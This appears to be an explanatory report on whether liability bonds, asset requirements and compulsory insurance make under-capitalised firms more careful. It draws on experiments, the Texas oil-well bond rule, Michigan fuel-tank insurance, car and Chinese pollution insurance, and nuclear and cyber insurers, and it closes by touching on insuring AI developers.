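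Under strict liability, students paid for the precaution 68% of the time when they could cover the harm and 64% of the time when they couldn't. Under negligence the figures were 69% and 72%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

The theory of the judgment-proof problem predicts the same result, so this finding is not evidence against it. The precaution costs 1 and lowers the chance of an accident by four percentage points, so it is worth buying for anyone with at least 25 to lose. The students always had at least 35. They had slightly more at stake when the harm was 50, because an accident then took everything they had instead of 30. The experiment included no injurers poor enough for the theory to predict carelessness.

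In sessions with no liability, students still bought the precaution half the time, even though it earned them nothing and protected only the other student. Those who rated themselves as more selfish bought it less often. Another experiment, *Laws and Norms*, compared fully enforced liability with liability enforced too weakly to deter a selfish person, and found that liability rules strengthen this kind of concern for others. Some judgment-proof people may therefore be more careful than the models predict, though it is less clear that companies would be.

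Garcia, Jacob and Lambert (2021), in *Efficiency of sharing liability rules*, tested injurers whose assets were below the threshold. In their experiment, 240 students in Strasbourg played in pairs as two firms that jointly caused a harm that was certain to occur. Each firm chose a level of precaution from 0 to 23. More precaution reduced the size of the harm, and the best level for society was about 13 for each firm. The table gives the average choices over 20 rounds, with ranges that cover two rules for dividing the damages.

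| Player's assets | Partner's assets | Predicted to be able to pay | Average precaution | Precaution in last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 20 | Yes | 15.5–15.9 | 15.6–15.7 |
| 80 | 20 | No | 2.1–3.4 | 0.1–0.2 |
| 55 | 120 | Yes | 7.8–9.0 | 8.7–9.1 |
| 20 | 120 | No | 0.9–3.1 | 0–1.6 |

Reducing a player's assets from 120 to 80, with the same partner, nearly eliminated the player's precaution. Players with 80 started with a precaution level of about 8, which fell almost to zero as they learned that precaution only cost them money. Players with 120 took more than the ideal amount of precaution, partly making up for a poor partner who took almost none.

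Two features of the Strasbourg design probably made the effect stronger. Precaution reduced the size of the harm, and the models predict all-or-nothing care in that case. Every student also played one of the two firms, so nobody bore the harm the firms left unpaid, whereas in Jena the victim was a real person. The Strasbourg result is still good evidence that people respond to limited liability roughly as the theory predicts, at least after some practice. But neither experiment required anyone to hold assets or buy insurance, so they cannot show what those remedies do.

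### What a surety bond does

The Texas rule relied on surety bonds. A surety is a third party, often an insurance company, that promises to pay a firm's obligations up to a set sum. If it has to pay, it may recover the money from the firm.

Suppose a firm in the running example must post a bond for the full harm of 100. After an accident, the surety pays the victims and takes whatever the firm has left. A firm with assets of 60 that the surety expects to be careful pays a premium of 4.44, which covers only the losses the surety could not recover. The firm takes care because it still has 55.56 at stake. It would not take care if it had ordinary insurance for the full 100 from an insurer that could not observe its precautions.

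These are the same figures as under an insurance requirement that lets firms count their own assets. In both cases the firm pays first and the insurer or surety covers the rest. The bond works like insurance when the firm has almost no assets. If the firm could easily pay 100 itself, the surety bears almost no risk, and the bond does little more than certify the firm's wealth. If the surety demanded collateral for the whole sum, the bond would become a pure asset requirement.

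According to the Texas Senate Research Center's *C.S.H.B. 942* (2003), Texas gave well operators a choice of posting a bond, a letter of credit or a cash deposit with their annual registration, and they could not operate without one. A letter of credit is a bank's promise to pay, and the bank expects the firm to repay it. The state wanted this security to fund plugging abandoned wells and cleaning up pollution when operators could not or would not do so.

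A surety that acts too late may recover little, because a failing firm may have no assets left or may owe them to other creditors. Sureties therefore try to get collateral, but they don't always succeed. In March 2026, a federal judge in Texas denied two sureties' request for about $105 million in collateral from a Houston company (Sine, 2026, *Insurers denied $105 million in collateral from Texas oil driller*).

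### The Texas rule and the firms that left

Texas passed the law in June 2001, and the Railroad Commission, which regulates oil and gas, put it into effect in March 2002. Firms had to comply at their next annual license renewal, so the rule was phased in month by month until February 2003. An earlier rule, from 1991, was only partial.

*Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower 2019) uses this rollout to measure the rule's effects. The Commission assigns renewal months, so firms could not choose when they became subject to the rule. In the online appendix, Boomhower finds no sign that firms with different renewal months differed in output or the number of leases they ran.

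Of about 8,200 Texas producers in the years before the rule, a fifth had annual revenue below $27,000 in 2010 dollars, and four fifths had less than about $1.05 million. Small firms specialized in leases that produced little, and even a modest bond could matter to them. The Texas House Research Organization's *HB 2020* gives one bonding option, in force from September 2004, as $2 per foot of well depth, or $6,000 for a 3,000-foot well. Firms could also buy a single blanket bond for all their wells.

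According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), insurers set the price of a driller's security based on whether the firm could cover environmental costs and on its history of safe operation.

Roughly 10% of producers left the industry in a normal year, compared with about 16% in the rollout year. Boomhower estimates the increase at 5 to 7 percentage points, which implies roughly 350 to 450 extra departures. The next table shows the share of firms already active before 1997 that left in each year, counted from March to February.

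| Firm size | 2001–02 | 2002–03 (rollout) | 2003–04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% | 8.4% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% | 6.6% |
| Third fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% | 5.3% |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% | 4.7% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% | 4.3% |
| All | 9.2% | 14.9% | 5.5% |

Almost all the firms that left were small, as the theory predicts. Exit rates then fell below their earlier level, so some of these firms may have been close to leaving anyway.

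Boomhower also compared Texas with Louisiana, to rule out a national shock such as a change in oil prices. The results were similar:

| Outcome | Change in Texas | Change relative to Louisiana |
|---|---|---|
| Share of firms leaving during the rollout | +5 to +7 points | +7.5 points |
| Share of departing firms that orphaned wells | −4.7 points | −4.6 points |
| Well blowouts per active drilling rig | −66% to −69% | −51% |
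| Violations of water-protection rules per lease | −22% to −24% | Not estimated |
| Output of the smallest 80% of firms | −5% | −7%, but anywhere from −17% to +3% |

### What happened to the wells

An orphan well is an unplugged well whose operator is gone. It can leak into groundwater or give off methane, and the state may have to pay to plug it. Before the rule took full effect, small firms that left the industry orphaned about 9 wells for every 100 leases they had run. Afterwards, when departing firms were covered by bonds, they orphaned about 3 per 100 leases.

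Excluding firms that cannot get a bond can cause harm if those firms abandon their wells. This was a danger in the rollout year, because the firms that left to avoid the rule had not posted bonds. More small firms than usual left that year, but they orphaned 9.2 wells per 100 leases, close to the average of 8.6 over the five years to February 2003.

Many leases went to new operators instead. In the rollout year, 15.6% of leases held by the smallest 60% of firms changed hands, compared with 9.0% in the years just before and after. The rate for their high-quality leases rose from 3.9% to 12.8%. Leases held by the largest firms changed hands no more often than usual. Most of the extra transfers came in the month when a firm's license was due for renewal and the two months before, which is strong evidence that the bond caused them.

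### How solid the environmental gains are

The fall in orphan wells is the most convincing environmental result, because it appears among small firms and when departing firms first had bonds. Boomhower counted the wells from a 2014 list that leaves out those the state had already plugged. The list could understate the fall because the state had more time to plug wells from before the rule, or overstate it because bond money may have helped the state plug later ones faster. Plugging is also a nearly certain cost at the end of a well's life, while the models are mainly about accidents that may never happen.

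Blowouts, which are closer to the accidents in the models, fell the most. But half the records do not reliably identify the operator, so the figures cover the whole state and cannot be used to tell whether small firms accounted for the improvement.

Violations of water-protection rules fell mainly among small firms. The drop began after the law passed in June 2001, nine months before any firm needed a bond. Firms may have been improving their records before a surety examined them, or something else may have changed around then. Boomhower checked the Commission's other new rules from 2001 and 2002 and found them mostly procedural.

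The drop in violations came partly from better practices and partly from a change in which firms were operating. According to the American Economic Association's summary, the small drillers with the worst environmental records left the market. In Shavell's model, a pure asset requirement can work only by changing which firms operate.

### Costly exclusion or useful removal

The Texas departures probably include both firms that should not have operated and firms that should have stayed but couldn't pay for a bond, because sureties considered a firm's finances as well as its record.

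Still, most of the evidence suggests that the rule did little of the damage Shavell warned about. In the model, whatever an excluded person would have gained is lost, but another operator can take over an oil lease and pump the oil still in the ground. The good leases changed hands at more than three times the usual rate, and Boomhower finds that most of the production went to larger firms with better environmental records.

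The lost output was also small. The size distribution of Texas producers implies that the smallest 80% supplied less than 30% of the state's output, so a 5% fall in their production was less than 1.5% of the total, even if other firms replaced none of it. Boomhower describes the lost production as high-cost and says its cost to society may have exceeded its benefit.

Some of the departing firms may be ones that should have stayed, but the study cannot count them because nobody measured what each firm earned or what a surety would have charged it. Boomhower roughly estimates the damage from an average orphan well at about $120,000 in 2012 dollars, but $109,000 of this is the risk to groundwater, which is based on a survey of what Texas households would pay to prevent contamination and a chance of about 3% that an orphan well contaminates a water source. The remaining $11,000 covers methane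 and the cost of plugging.

After the rule, departing firms orphaned about 3 wells a month instead of 16. That reduction is worth about $19 million a year if groundwater risk is included and less than $2 million if it is not. Neither figure includes the benefit of fewer blowouts. The rule seems worthwhile at the higher figure, but at the lower one its worth depends on how much the departing firms and their successors lost.

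Some people in the industry thought the rule excluded too many operators. Oil & Gas Journal's *TIPRO, TRC at odds over independents' bond requirements* reported that regional oil associations and a group of legislators were pressing to roll it back. Critics suggested "good guy" waivers for some operators. A defender of the program answered that a significant number were getting bonds or letters of credit. Both sides could be right, since most small firms stayed but several hundred more than usual left.

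The Texas evidence applies best to activities that another firm can easily take over. If a firm with few assets had an idea or skill that nobody else could use, excluding it would harm society much more than transferring an oil lease to another firm does. Texas also never tested a pure asset requirement, because firms could buy a bond instead of holding the money. A rule that accepted only cash would presumably have driven out more firms, including some with good records.

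### When bonds fall behind costs

A bond's face value limits the incentive it gives a firm to meet its obligations. The research institute IEEFA reports that the average cost of plugging an orphan well in Texas rose from $23,807 in 2016 to $55,629 in 2026. The wells plugged in 2026 had an average depth of 3,062 feet. At the 2004 rate of $2 a foot, the bond for a well of that depth would be $6,124, or 11% of the 2026 cost. Even if a firm could plug the well for half of what the state pays, it would spend far less by abandoning the well and repaying the surety in full.

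Orphan wells have remained a problem in Texas. GDHM's *RRC Sunset Review Part III* reports 18,000 in 2002, 7,000 in 2010 and 9,715 in 2015, and The Texas Tribune (2025) reports nearly 8,900. These totals are a poor test of the bond rule because the state also plugs wells with other money, and Boomhower warns that the Commission's older counts included many wells that were only temporarily inactive. Texas has since passed a law on plugging inactive wells, which the Commission must start enforcing in September 2027.

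Wyoming raised its bond requirements in 2015, after a collapse in coalbed methane left it with almost 4,000 abandoned wells and far too little bond money to clean them up. The advocacy group Accountable.US (2023) says in *Wyoming Bonding Case Study* that the industry has flourished since. That growth doesn't show that the higher bonds were harmless, because energy prices and new drilling methods also affect production. Boomhower's comparisons between firms and with another state are much better evidence.

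Opponents of higher bonds also question whether anyone would supply them. In New Mexico, *Rebuttal Testimony of Douglas Emerick* (2025) criticized the case for a proposed increase as a theoretical model and focused on whether the surety and insurance markets could support the increase. This objection matters for the choice between the two remedies because, if sureties refuse to cover small firms or cover them only against full collateral, a bond requirement becomes an asset requirement in practice.

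## Studies of whether required insurance makes injurers more careful

In theory, compulsory insurance makes people with few assets more careful if insurers charge less to those who take precautions, and less careful if the premium is the same either way. The clearest test comes from American gas stations, because owners in one state had to switch from a flat fee to premiums that depended on the condition of their tanks. Car insurers knew much less about how their customers drove. Studies of pollution insurance in China disagree, and the link between premiums and precautions there varied from place to place.

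### Fuel tanks in Michigan

Gasoline that leaks from an underground tank can contaminate drinking water. Many gas stations are small businesses, and cleaning up a serious leak can cost more than all of a station's future profits. Federal rules issued in 1988 therefore required owners to show that they could pay. Most had to buy at least $1 million of coverage per leak or join a state fund that offered similar protection.

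*Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) compared Michigan with Illinois and Indiana. All three states set up nearly identical funds in 1988 or 1989. Owners in such funds typically paid $100 a year per tank, whatever its condition, and gasoline taxes paid for most of the rest. By the mid-1990s the funds in Michigan and Illinois were insolvent. Illinois raised its fuel tax and kept its fund, but Michigan closed its fund to new claims, and from July 1995 its tank owners had to buy private insurance.

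Private insurers charged much more for tanks that were likely to leak. The table shows the annual premiums three insurers charged in 1997 for a typical three-tank system. Under the flat fee, the owner would have paid about $300 a year.

| Installed | Tanks and piping | Insurer A | Insurer B | Insurer C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Fiberglass tanks, double-walled piping | $1,350 | $825 | $1,320 |
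| 1991 | Coated steel, with corrosion protection | $1,500 | $1,250 | $1,320 |
| 1985 | Bare steel, with corrosion protection | $3,500 | $1,500 | $2,563 |
| 1975 | Bare steel, no corrosion protection | Refused | $3,800 | $5,610 |

These prices made some precautions worth buying. A double-walled tank cost about $2,600 to $3,000 more than a basic one, but at one large insurer's 2004 rates it saved more than $5,300 in premiums over 30 years, after discounting. Replacing three 25-year-old tanks a year early saved about $3,300 in premiums, while paying for the new tanks a year sooner cost about $2,700. An owner in Illinois would have paid the same costs but saved nothing on the fee. The same insurer also raised the premium by 10% to 20% after a leak.

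Leaks fell in all three states, partly because federal standards required owners to protect or replace old steel tanks by the end of 1998. They fell most in Michigan. The table gives leaks per 100 sites per year. The figures for all sites include closed ones, which rarely leak.

| State | All sites, 1990–94 | All sites, 1996–2003 | Change | Sites open throughout, 1990–94 | Sites open throughout, 1996–2003 | Change |
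|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 6.51 | 2.56 | −61% | 8.08 | 3.51 | −57% |
| Illinois | 5.23 | 2.82 | −46% | 6.27 | 3.72 | −41% |
| Indiana | 3.62 | 1.84 | −49% | 6.04 | 3.84 | −36% |

Leaks per 100 sites fell by 1.53 more in Michigan than in Illinois. Yin and colleagues calculate that this amounts to about 3,200 fewer leaks over eight years and about $400 million less in cleanup costs.

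That estimate assumes that without the switch, Michigan's rate would have fallen by the same number of leaks per 100 sites as Illinois's. Michigan had more leaks to begin with, so it may be more reasonable to assume the same percentage fall. In that case, private insurance prevented about 2,000 leaks if Illinois is the comparison, or 1,600 if Indiana is. The lower figure is more than a fifth of the leaks Michigan would otherwise have had.

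### Safer stations or fewer dangerous ones

Insurance could have reduced leaks by making owners more careful or by driving the most dangerous stations out of business. Yin and colleagues find that each accounts for about half of Michigan's greater reduction in leaks compared with Illinois.

Stations that stayed open throughout the period give the best evidence of care, because their improvement cannot come from other stations opening or closing. These stations reduced their number of tanks by 16% in Michigan, while the number hardly changed in Illinois and Indiana. Tanks more than 20 years old became more common in Illinois and Indiana but not in Michigan. Nobody had kept records of maintenance or protective equipment, so Yin and colleagues had to infer most of the improvement in care from the leaks.

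The evidence on closures is weaker. Sites closed at almost the same rate in Michigan as in Illinois, but the ones that closed in Michigan had leaked more often. Yin and colleagues suggest that high premiums led owners to close them. But the sites that eventually closed in Michigan were already leaking 1.7 times as often as those that closed in Illinois before the switch, and 1.8 times as often afterwards. Part of the difference may reflect Michigan's older tanks.

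Owners might also have reported fewer leaks once a claim could raise their premiums. Yin and colleagues doubt that this explains the result. Owners who failed to report a suspected leak faced a penalty of $11,000 a day, and an insurer could cancel the coverage of an owner who hid one. State inspectors checked 30% to 40% of tanks each year in both Michigan and Illinois, and buyers normally tested a site before purchase.

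A harder problem is that only one state changed its policy. The study's standard errors allow for mistakes in recording leaks, but not for other changes in Michigan at the same time. The federal deadline of 1998 could also have prevented more leaks there, since Michigan had more old tanks. But the gap between Michigan and Illinois had already narrowed in 1996, before the deadline. Nine other states have since closed their funds to new claims, and Yin and colleagues called for similar studies there.

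The result is still fairly strong evidence that injurers respond when premiums depend on precautions. Owners couldn't choose between the two systems, so the result can't be due to the safest owners choosing private insurance. However, private policies differed from the state funds in more than price. Insurers could refuse to cover an old tank and required owners to pay at least the first $5,000 or $10,000 of a claim.

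The study compares two kinds of coverage, so it cannot show whether Michigan's owners were more careful than they would have been without any insurance requirement. In the models, care is lowest under full coverage at a flat price, and the state funds came close to that. Owners could therefore have taken more care under private insurance than under the state funds, but no more than they would have taken with only their own assets at stake.

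There are reasons to think it would have done so here. In *Can environmental insurance succeed where other strategies fail?*, Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011) argue that fines do little to deter small firms, which can go bankrupt, and that firms ignore rules requiring precautions because regulators cannot monitor every site. An insurer collects premiums in advance and can check a tank's age and construction fairly cheaply. Daily maintenance is much harder to check, so some insurers gave owners incentives to use particular maintenance contractors.

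### Compulsory car insurance

During the period covered by the main American study, car insurers could charge more after a crash but could not observe how carefully someone drove from day to day. The laws also required a fixed minimum of coverage. In the models, moral hazard is worse when insurers cannot observe care and when the law fixes a minimum of coverage.

Cohen and Dehejia (2003) used data on the 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1970 to 1998 in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, published in the *Journal of Law and Economics* in 2004. Massachusetts had required car insurance since 1927, but most states adopted the requirement during the study period, 22 of them by 1975 and 45 by 1997. They could therefore compare changes in states that adopted a law with changes in states that had not yet done so.

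Many states adopted compulsory insurance together with a no-fault law, under which drivers claim from their own insurer and can sue only for more serious injuries. To separate the effects of the two laws, Cohen and Dehejia dropped the years in which a state had no-fault rules. They also controlled for constant differences between states, national trends, and factors such as income, unemployment and the share of young adults.

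They found that compulsory insurance reduced the share of uninsured drivers by 2.4 percentage points, from a base of about 13%. They then estimated how this affected traffic deaths, using only the changes in uninsured driving that the laws had caused. This method, known as instrumental variables, in effect divides a law's impact on deaths by its impact on the share of uninsured drivers.

The table shows the main estimates, with deaths given per million people per year. Each observation is one state in one year.

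| Estimate | Observations | Result | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of the law on uninsured drivers | 489 | −2.4 points | Yes |
| Effect of the law on deaths | 803 | −1.3 | No |
| The same, in the years close to adoption | 315 | +2.4 | No |
| Effect on deaths of 1 point fewer uninsured drivers | 489 | +6.1 | Yes |
| The same, in the years close to adoption | 183 | +1.3 | No |

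The fourth row gives the main evidence of moral hazard. Cohen and Dehejia estimate that each percentage point fall in uninsured driving raised traffic deaths by about 2%. This estimate implies that a law insuring another 2.4% of drivers would cause roughly 14 more deaths per million people.

But the direct estimate of the law's effect, in the second row, shows no increase. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 11 fewer deaths per million to 8 more, which excludes 14. Cohen and Dehejia suggest that the direct effect is small because people who stay uninsured drive more carefully to avoid being caught. That can't explain the gap between the two results, because the instrumental variables estimate is also based on the law's total effect on deaths, which includes those drivers. Most of the gap must come from the different observations used. Data on uninsured drivers begin in 1976, so the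 smaller sample omits the early years.

The size of the effect is also hard to believe. If the 1% of drivers who became insured had previously caused 1% of traffic deaths, they would have to cause three times as many as before to raise total deaths by 2%. The proportional increase would be smaller if they had already been especially dangerous. But drivers also risk their own lives in a crash, so they have a strong reason to be careful with or without insurance.

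The measure of uninsured driving compares injury claims involving uninsured drivers with claims against insured ones, so moral hazard can also affect the measure itself. If insurance makes people drive less carefully, claims against insured drivers rise and the uninsured share appears to fall, even if nobody has bought a policy. Cohen and Dehejia point out that this would not create the appearance of moral hazard if there were none. It could still distort the estimated size of the effect.

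Cohen and Dehejia also considered whether states adopted compulsory insurance because their roads were becoming more dangerous. Recent changes in deaths and uninsured driving did not predict which states would adopt a law, which is some evidence against this. However, legislatures may have acted on trends they expected, which the data cannot rule out.

The evidence that car insurance creates moral hazard is suggestive at best. *On the Road Again* found that between 1982 and 2006, traffic death rates were higher when states required drivers to carry more coverage. This is consistent with moral hazard, but states may have raised the minimum for reasons connected with accidents. An earlier study by Derrig and colleagues found no significant effect of compulsory insurance on death rates.

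The results for no-fault laws are somewhat stronger. Cohen and Dehejia estimate that limiting drivers' liability, on top of requiring insurance, raised traffic deaths by about 6%. The estimate was much smaller and no longer statistically significant when they used only the years around each law's adoption. If the 6% estimate is right, people drive less carefully when they face less liability, even though their own lives are also at risk.

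### Pollution insurance in China

Studies of Chinese firms reach opposite conclusions. In *New evidence of moral hazard*, Chen, Ding and colleagues (2022) compared firms as environmental liability insurance was adopted at different times, and found that firms put less effort into treating water pollution after adoption. The drop was smaller where regulators supervised firms strictly and among firms with strong environmental awareness.

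The best evidence on the other side comes from Shenzhen, which the Paulson Institute's *Shenzhen Establishes Pilot for Mandatory Environmental Pollution Liability Insurance* describes as one of China's pioneering local pilots. The city required 1,066 companies in ten industries to buy insurance. Cassidy, Wu and Zhang (2024) studied Shenzhen's electroplating and circuit board manufacturers in *Pollution Liability Insurance and Corporate Environmental Compliance in China*.

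They compared the change in violations among these manufacturers with the change in industries that did not have to insure. They then made the same comparison in a neighboring city without the mandate and took the difference between the two results. This removes trends that affected the whole city and trends that affected the industry in both cities.

The mandate reduced environmental violations by 0.48 per firm per year, or 72%, which implies a fall from about 0.67 to 0.19. But only about half of the firms bought insurance, and the uninsured firms improved too. The version of the study published in June 2026 suggests that firms expected to have to insure eventually and thought past violations would raise their premiums.

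Cassidy and colleagues estimate that insured firms committed about 0.09 more violations a year than uninsured ones, which is large compared with the 0.19 that remained. They found some evidence that the cause was moral hazard rather than dirtier firms being more likely to buy insurance. If so, both effects in the models occurred in Shenzhen. The prospect of cheaper premiums made firms more careful, and having coverage offset part of that gain.

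Uninsured firms may also have improved because being named in an official list made them expect more inspections, or because Shenzhen tightened enforcement in the same industries at the same time. The comparison with other industries and another city would not remove an effect specific to these firms. The results are therefore better evidence that the mandate as a whole reduced violations than that premiums did.

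#### Why the Chinese results may differ

The studies probably disagree partly because firms faced different requirements. China has encouraged this insurance more often than it has required it. According to Dezan Shira & Associates' *China Forces Compulsory Insurance on Heavy Polluters* (2013), the government introduced the system in 2007. Guidance in 2013 offered environmental funds and better access to bank loans to firms that bought insurance. Uninsured firms risked worse environmental assessments and lower credit ratings. Chambers' *Environmental Law 2025* (2025) reports that China still had no national requirement, although some local pilots were compulsory, and that local governments subsidized premiums.

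Cheap insurance that brings other benefits could attract firms that care little about the coverage. A subsidy that covers a share of the premium also weakens the incentive to be careful, because the firm keeps only part of any discount it earns. Firms in Shenzhen, by contrast, seem to have expected violations to cost them money.

The studies also measured different kinds of behavior. Peak Re's *Environmental liability on the verge of becoming compulsory in China* says that the early pilots covered only sudden, accidental pollution. Those policies did not cover the gradual pollution a factory causes by routinely discharging untreated water, so the fall in water treatment found by Chen and colleagues does not follow directly from either form of moral hazard in the models. Firms may have treated insurance as a substitute for other environmental efforts, or regulators may have relaxed their oversight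 once firms were insured. The weaker effect under strict supervision is consistent with the second explanation.

*Environmental pollution liability insurance pilot policy and enterprise green transformation* finds that a 2008 pilot of the insurance encouraged listed companies to become greener. Listed companies are likely to be larger and richer than most firms, so they are less useful for studying injurers who cannot pay. *A Study on the Impact of Environmental Liability Insurance on Industrial Carbon* (2025) links the insurance to lower carbon emissions across provinces, but carbon dioxide is not the kind of accidental pollution these policies cover. Neither result is good evidence about whether insurance prevents accidents.

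The studies of Shenzhen and Michigan suggest that required insurance can improve injurers' behavior when they expect to pay more for being careless. Chen and colleagues show that it does not always do so, though their result may reflect how China promoted insurance more than the insurance itself.

### Rare accidents and asset requirements

All these studies concern fairly common events. Michigan had more than 1,500 leaks a year before its policy change, so insurers had plenty of claims to show which tanks leaked. A typical cleanup in the early to mid-1990s cost $60,000 to $100,000, far below the $1 million of required coverage. The studies therefore provide little evidence about accidents so rare that insurers have almost no claims to learn from, or so large that most of the harm exceeds the coverage.

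None of the studies compares an insurance requirement with an asset requirement for the same injurers. The fuel tank rules came closest to allowing this, because large companies could pass a strict financial test instead of buying insurance. But few companies used the test where a state fund was available, and those that could pass it would differ from small stations in many other ways.

The most useful test would involve firms with enough assets to be careful without insurance, because these are the firms that might become careless if they had to buy it. Researchers could study them if one state switched from requiring firms to hold their own assets to requiring insurance, while a similar state kept its asset requirement.

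## How well insurers can observe precautions, from nuclear plants to AI developers

An insurer can easily check a fuel tank's age and construction, which determine much of the risk. Precautions at a nuclear plant or in a company's computer network are much harder to judge. Nuclear insurers send engineers to inspect plants, while cyber insurers relied for years on questionnaires. Companies that train the most capable AI models are harder still to assess, because there is no agreed way to measure some of the risks.

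### Insurers' tools and the dispute over them

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* is the source for most of the tools in the table. They differ in how much the insurer has to know and in how well they work on a customer who cannot pay full damages.

| Tool | What the insurer has to know | Effect on a judgment-proof customer |
|---|---|---|
| Premiums that depend on precautions | How careful the customer is, before setting the price | Strong, because the customer pays in advance |
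| Conditions of coverage, or refusal to insure | Whether the customer has taken particular precautions | Strong if the law requires insurance |
| Inspection during the policy | Whether the customer is still careful | Strong if the insurer can raise the price or cancel |
| Deductibles | Nothing | Limited to what the customer still owns |
| Refusing to pay after careless conduct | How careful the customer was, after the accident | Weak, and victims may go unpaid |

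Insurers can also pay for safety research, spread good practices and lobby for stricter regulation, none of which requires them to observe individual customers.

Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue's *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012) made an influential case for relying on insurers. In a shorter version for the Cato Institute, they argue that good rules require information about how people behave and how they should. Government regulators have no general advantage in getting this information, and their pay does not depend on results. Insurers build large databases of claims to set prices, and a Jotwell review of the article adds that competition gives them a motive to reduce risks.

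Supporters also cite past cases in which insurers promoted safety. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, notes that fire insurers in eighteenth-century Philadelphia encouraged building in brick, and that car insurers funded crash ratings and lobbied for airbags. After American states made employers liable for workplace injuries in the 1910s, insurers sent inspectors into factories, and injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945. These cases show that insurers sometimes work on safety, but they don't show how much difference insurers made. Machinery and working practices also improved over those two decades, and liability gave employers a new reason to be careful whether or not they were insured.

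Cristian Trout, who also wrote *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, is a research fellow at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. The start-up helps insurers price AI risk and would gain from a larger market for AI insurance. Trout finished the research before joining, and the company did not fund it.

In a 2022 reply to the optimists, Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz accepted that insurers fight moral hazard but pointed out that insurance also creates it. An insurer that restores only half the care its customers gave up when they became insured has not made anyone safer than they would be without insurance. Sceptics also cite insurers that underpriced policies to win customers, and others that encouraged box-ticking or helped customers hide information.

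Abraham and Schwarcz's objection is weak for injurers who would take no care without insurance, because insurance cannot make them any less careful. It is stronger for injurers who own just enough to have a reason to take care, but would own too little after paying a premium.

### Nuclear plants

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires operators of American nuclear plants to show that they can pay for accidents. The Act lets them do so in several ways, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission told Congress in 2021 that they had always bought insurance. A single pool of insurance companies, American Nuclear Insurers, writes all their liability coverage.

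The pool employs engineers and radiation specialists. American Nuclear Insurers' *Engineering for Safety* explains that they inspect sites to reduce the risk to the pool's members and to gather information for deciding whom to insure and at what price. What the engineers find can therefore affect a plant's premium, as observed care does in Shavell's model. According to American Nuclear Insurers' *Engineering*, they also review operating incidents and planned modifications and write technical guidance for plant operators.

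They also assess reactors that have not been built yet. On a podcast from the insurance broker WTW (2026), Seth Breitmaier, an engineering director at the pool, discussed how insurers examine new projects. A new design has no accident history, so engineers have to work out from the design and the site what could go wrong.

The pool can draw on outside inspections and risk models of a kind available to few other insurers. Its own inspections supplement those of the NRC and of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body. In 2019, NRC inspectors made 422 findings and rated more than 99% of them as having very low significance for safety or security. The NRC has also built 68 computer models that together cover all 94 American power reactors. Each model estimates how likely a chain of equipment failures and human errors is to damage the reactor core.

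Even so, comparing one plant with another is difficult. When operators studied the danger from earthquakes, fires and other external events in the 1990s, their estimates of the chance of core damage varied by several orders of magnitude. The earthquake estimates varied partly because the plants and their locations differed, and partly because the analysts used different methods and assumptions. An insurer that based its discounts on such estimates might charge an operator less because its analyst had made optimistic assumptions.

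Trout argues that nuclear insurers nevertheless priced the risk well. By the 1970s they estimated about one serious incident per 400 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). Trout says this proved to be the right order of magnitude, unlike the estimate of one in 20,000 in a government report of the time. The comparison is fair only if both figures describe the same kind of event. The NRC's 2021 report puts the chance of core damage somewhere in the United States at about 0.5% a year, which for 94 reactors is about one in 19,000 reactor-years. That is close to the figure Trout rejects, although it comes from models and describes plants after decades of improvement.

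With an accurate estimate of average risk, an insurer could work out how much to charge the industry as a whole. But premiums give a plant's owner a reason to be careful only if the insurer can tell that plant from a riskier one.

Serious incidents at American nuclear plants have fallen more than tenfold, and Trout gives insurers a good share of the credit. They may deserve some, but the NRC also changed its approach after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 and later introduced new inspections and risk studies. Every plant buys insurance, so there are no uninsured plants for comparison.

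#### Who pays above the insurers' limit

Insurers' stake in a nuclear accident is limited. In 1982 they covered the first $160 million of damage. Above that, the owners of the country's 80 large reactors had to contribute up to $5 million per reactor, or $400 million in total. The maximum contribution has since risen to $158 million per reactor, or about $15 billion for 94 reactors.

After an accident at any reactor, the owners of all reactors contribute equally to this second layer. With 80 reactors, the owner of the one that failed would pay only 1/80 of it. The arrangement therefore gives an owner little extra reason to run its own plant carefully, though the risk of losing the reactor is already a strong reason. Because the owners of the other 79 reactors would share the cost, they also have a reason to watch how the plant is run.

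A separate insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, covers damage to the plants themselves. It is a mutual, meaning its policyholders own it. InsuranceNewsNet reports that the mutual uses staff and contract nuclear engineers to prevent losses, and that it can charge each member up to ten times the annual premium if claims exceed its funds. It has never made such a charge. Members must have an investment-grade credit rating or post collateral, so the mutual in effect combines insurance with an asset requirement. A mutual like this would be harder to run for firms with few assets.

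### Cyber insurance

In October 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security held a meeting on how to expand the cyber insurance market. Officials hoped that insurers would learn from claims which security measures worked and offer discounts to companies that used them. Insurers could also update their policies every year, while a new regulation might take many years.

The market grew, but Daniel Schwarcz, the sceptic of 2022, and Josephine Wolff, who studies cybersecurity policy, argue that it did little for security. They give several reasons in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (2025).

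Cyber insurers started with poor data. Companies did not have to report most incidents, and attackers changed their methods whenever defences improved, so past claims did not predict future ones well. A surge in ransomware, in which attackers lock a company's files and demand payment, surprised insurers in 2019 and 2020, and they raised premiums sharply.

Cyber insurers also had trouble judging their customers' security. Testing a large company's network takes time and expertise, so insurers sent out long questionnaires instead. A company could truthfully answer that it used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, and still have old accounts without it. Most insurers based premiums on a company's revenue and industry, so a company that spent more on security paid the same premium.

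This is close to the case in which insurers cannot observe care, but an insurer doesn't need perfect information. Suppose that people with assets of 20 in the running example have to insure up to 100, and that the insurer tests whether they are careful. It charges the careful premium of 8.89 to those who pass and 14.12 to those who fail. Careful people always pass, but some careless people do too.

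| Careless people who pass | Expected cost if careful | Expected cost if careless | Takes care? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.49 | 15.00 | Yes |
| 50% | 12.49 | 12.78 | Yes |
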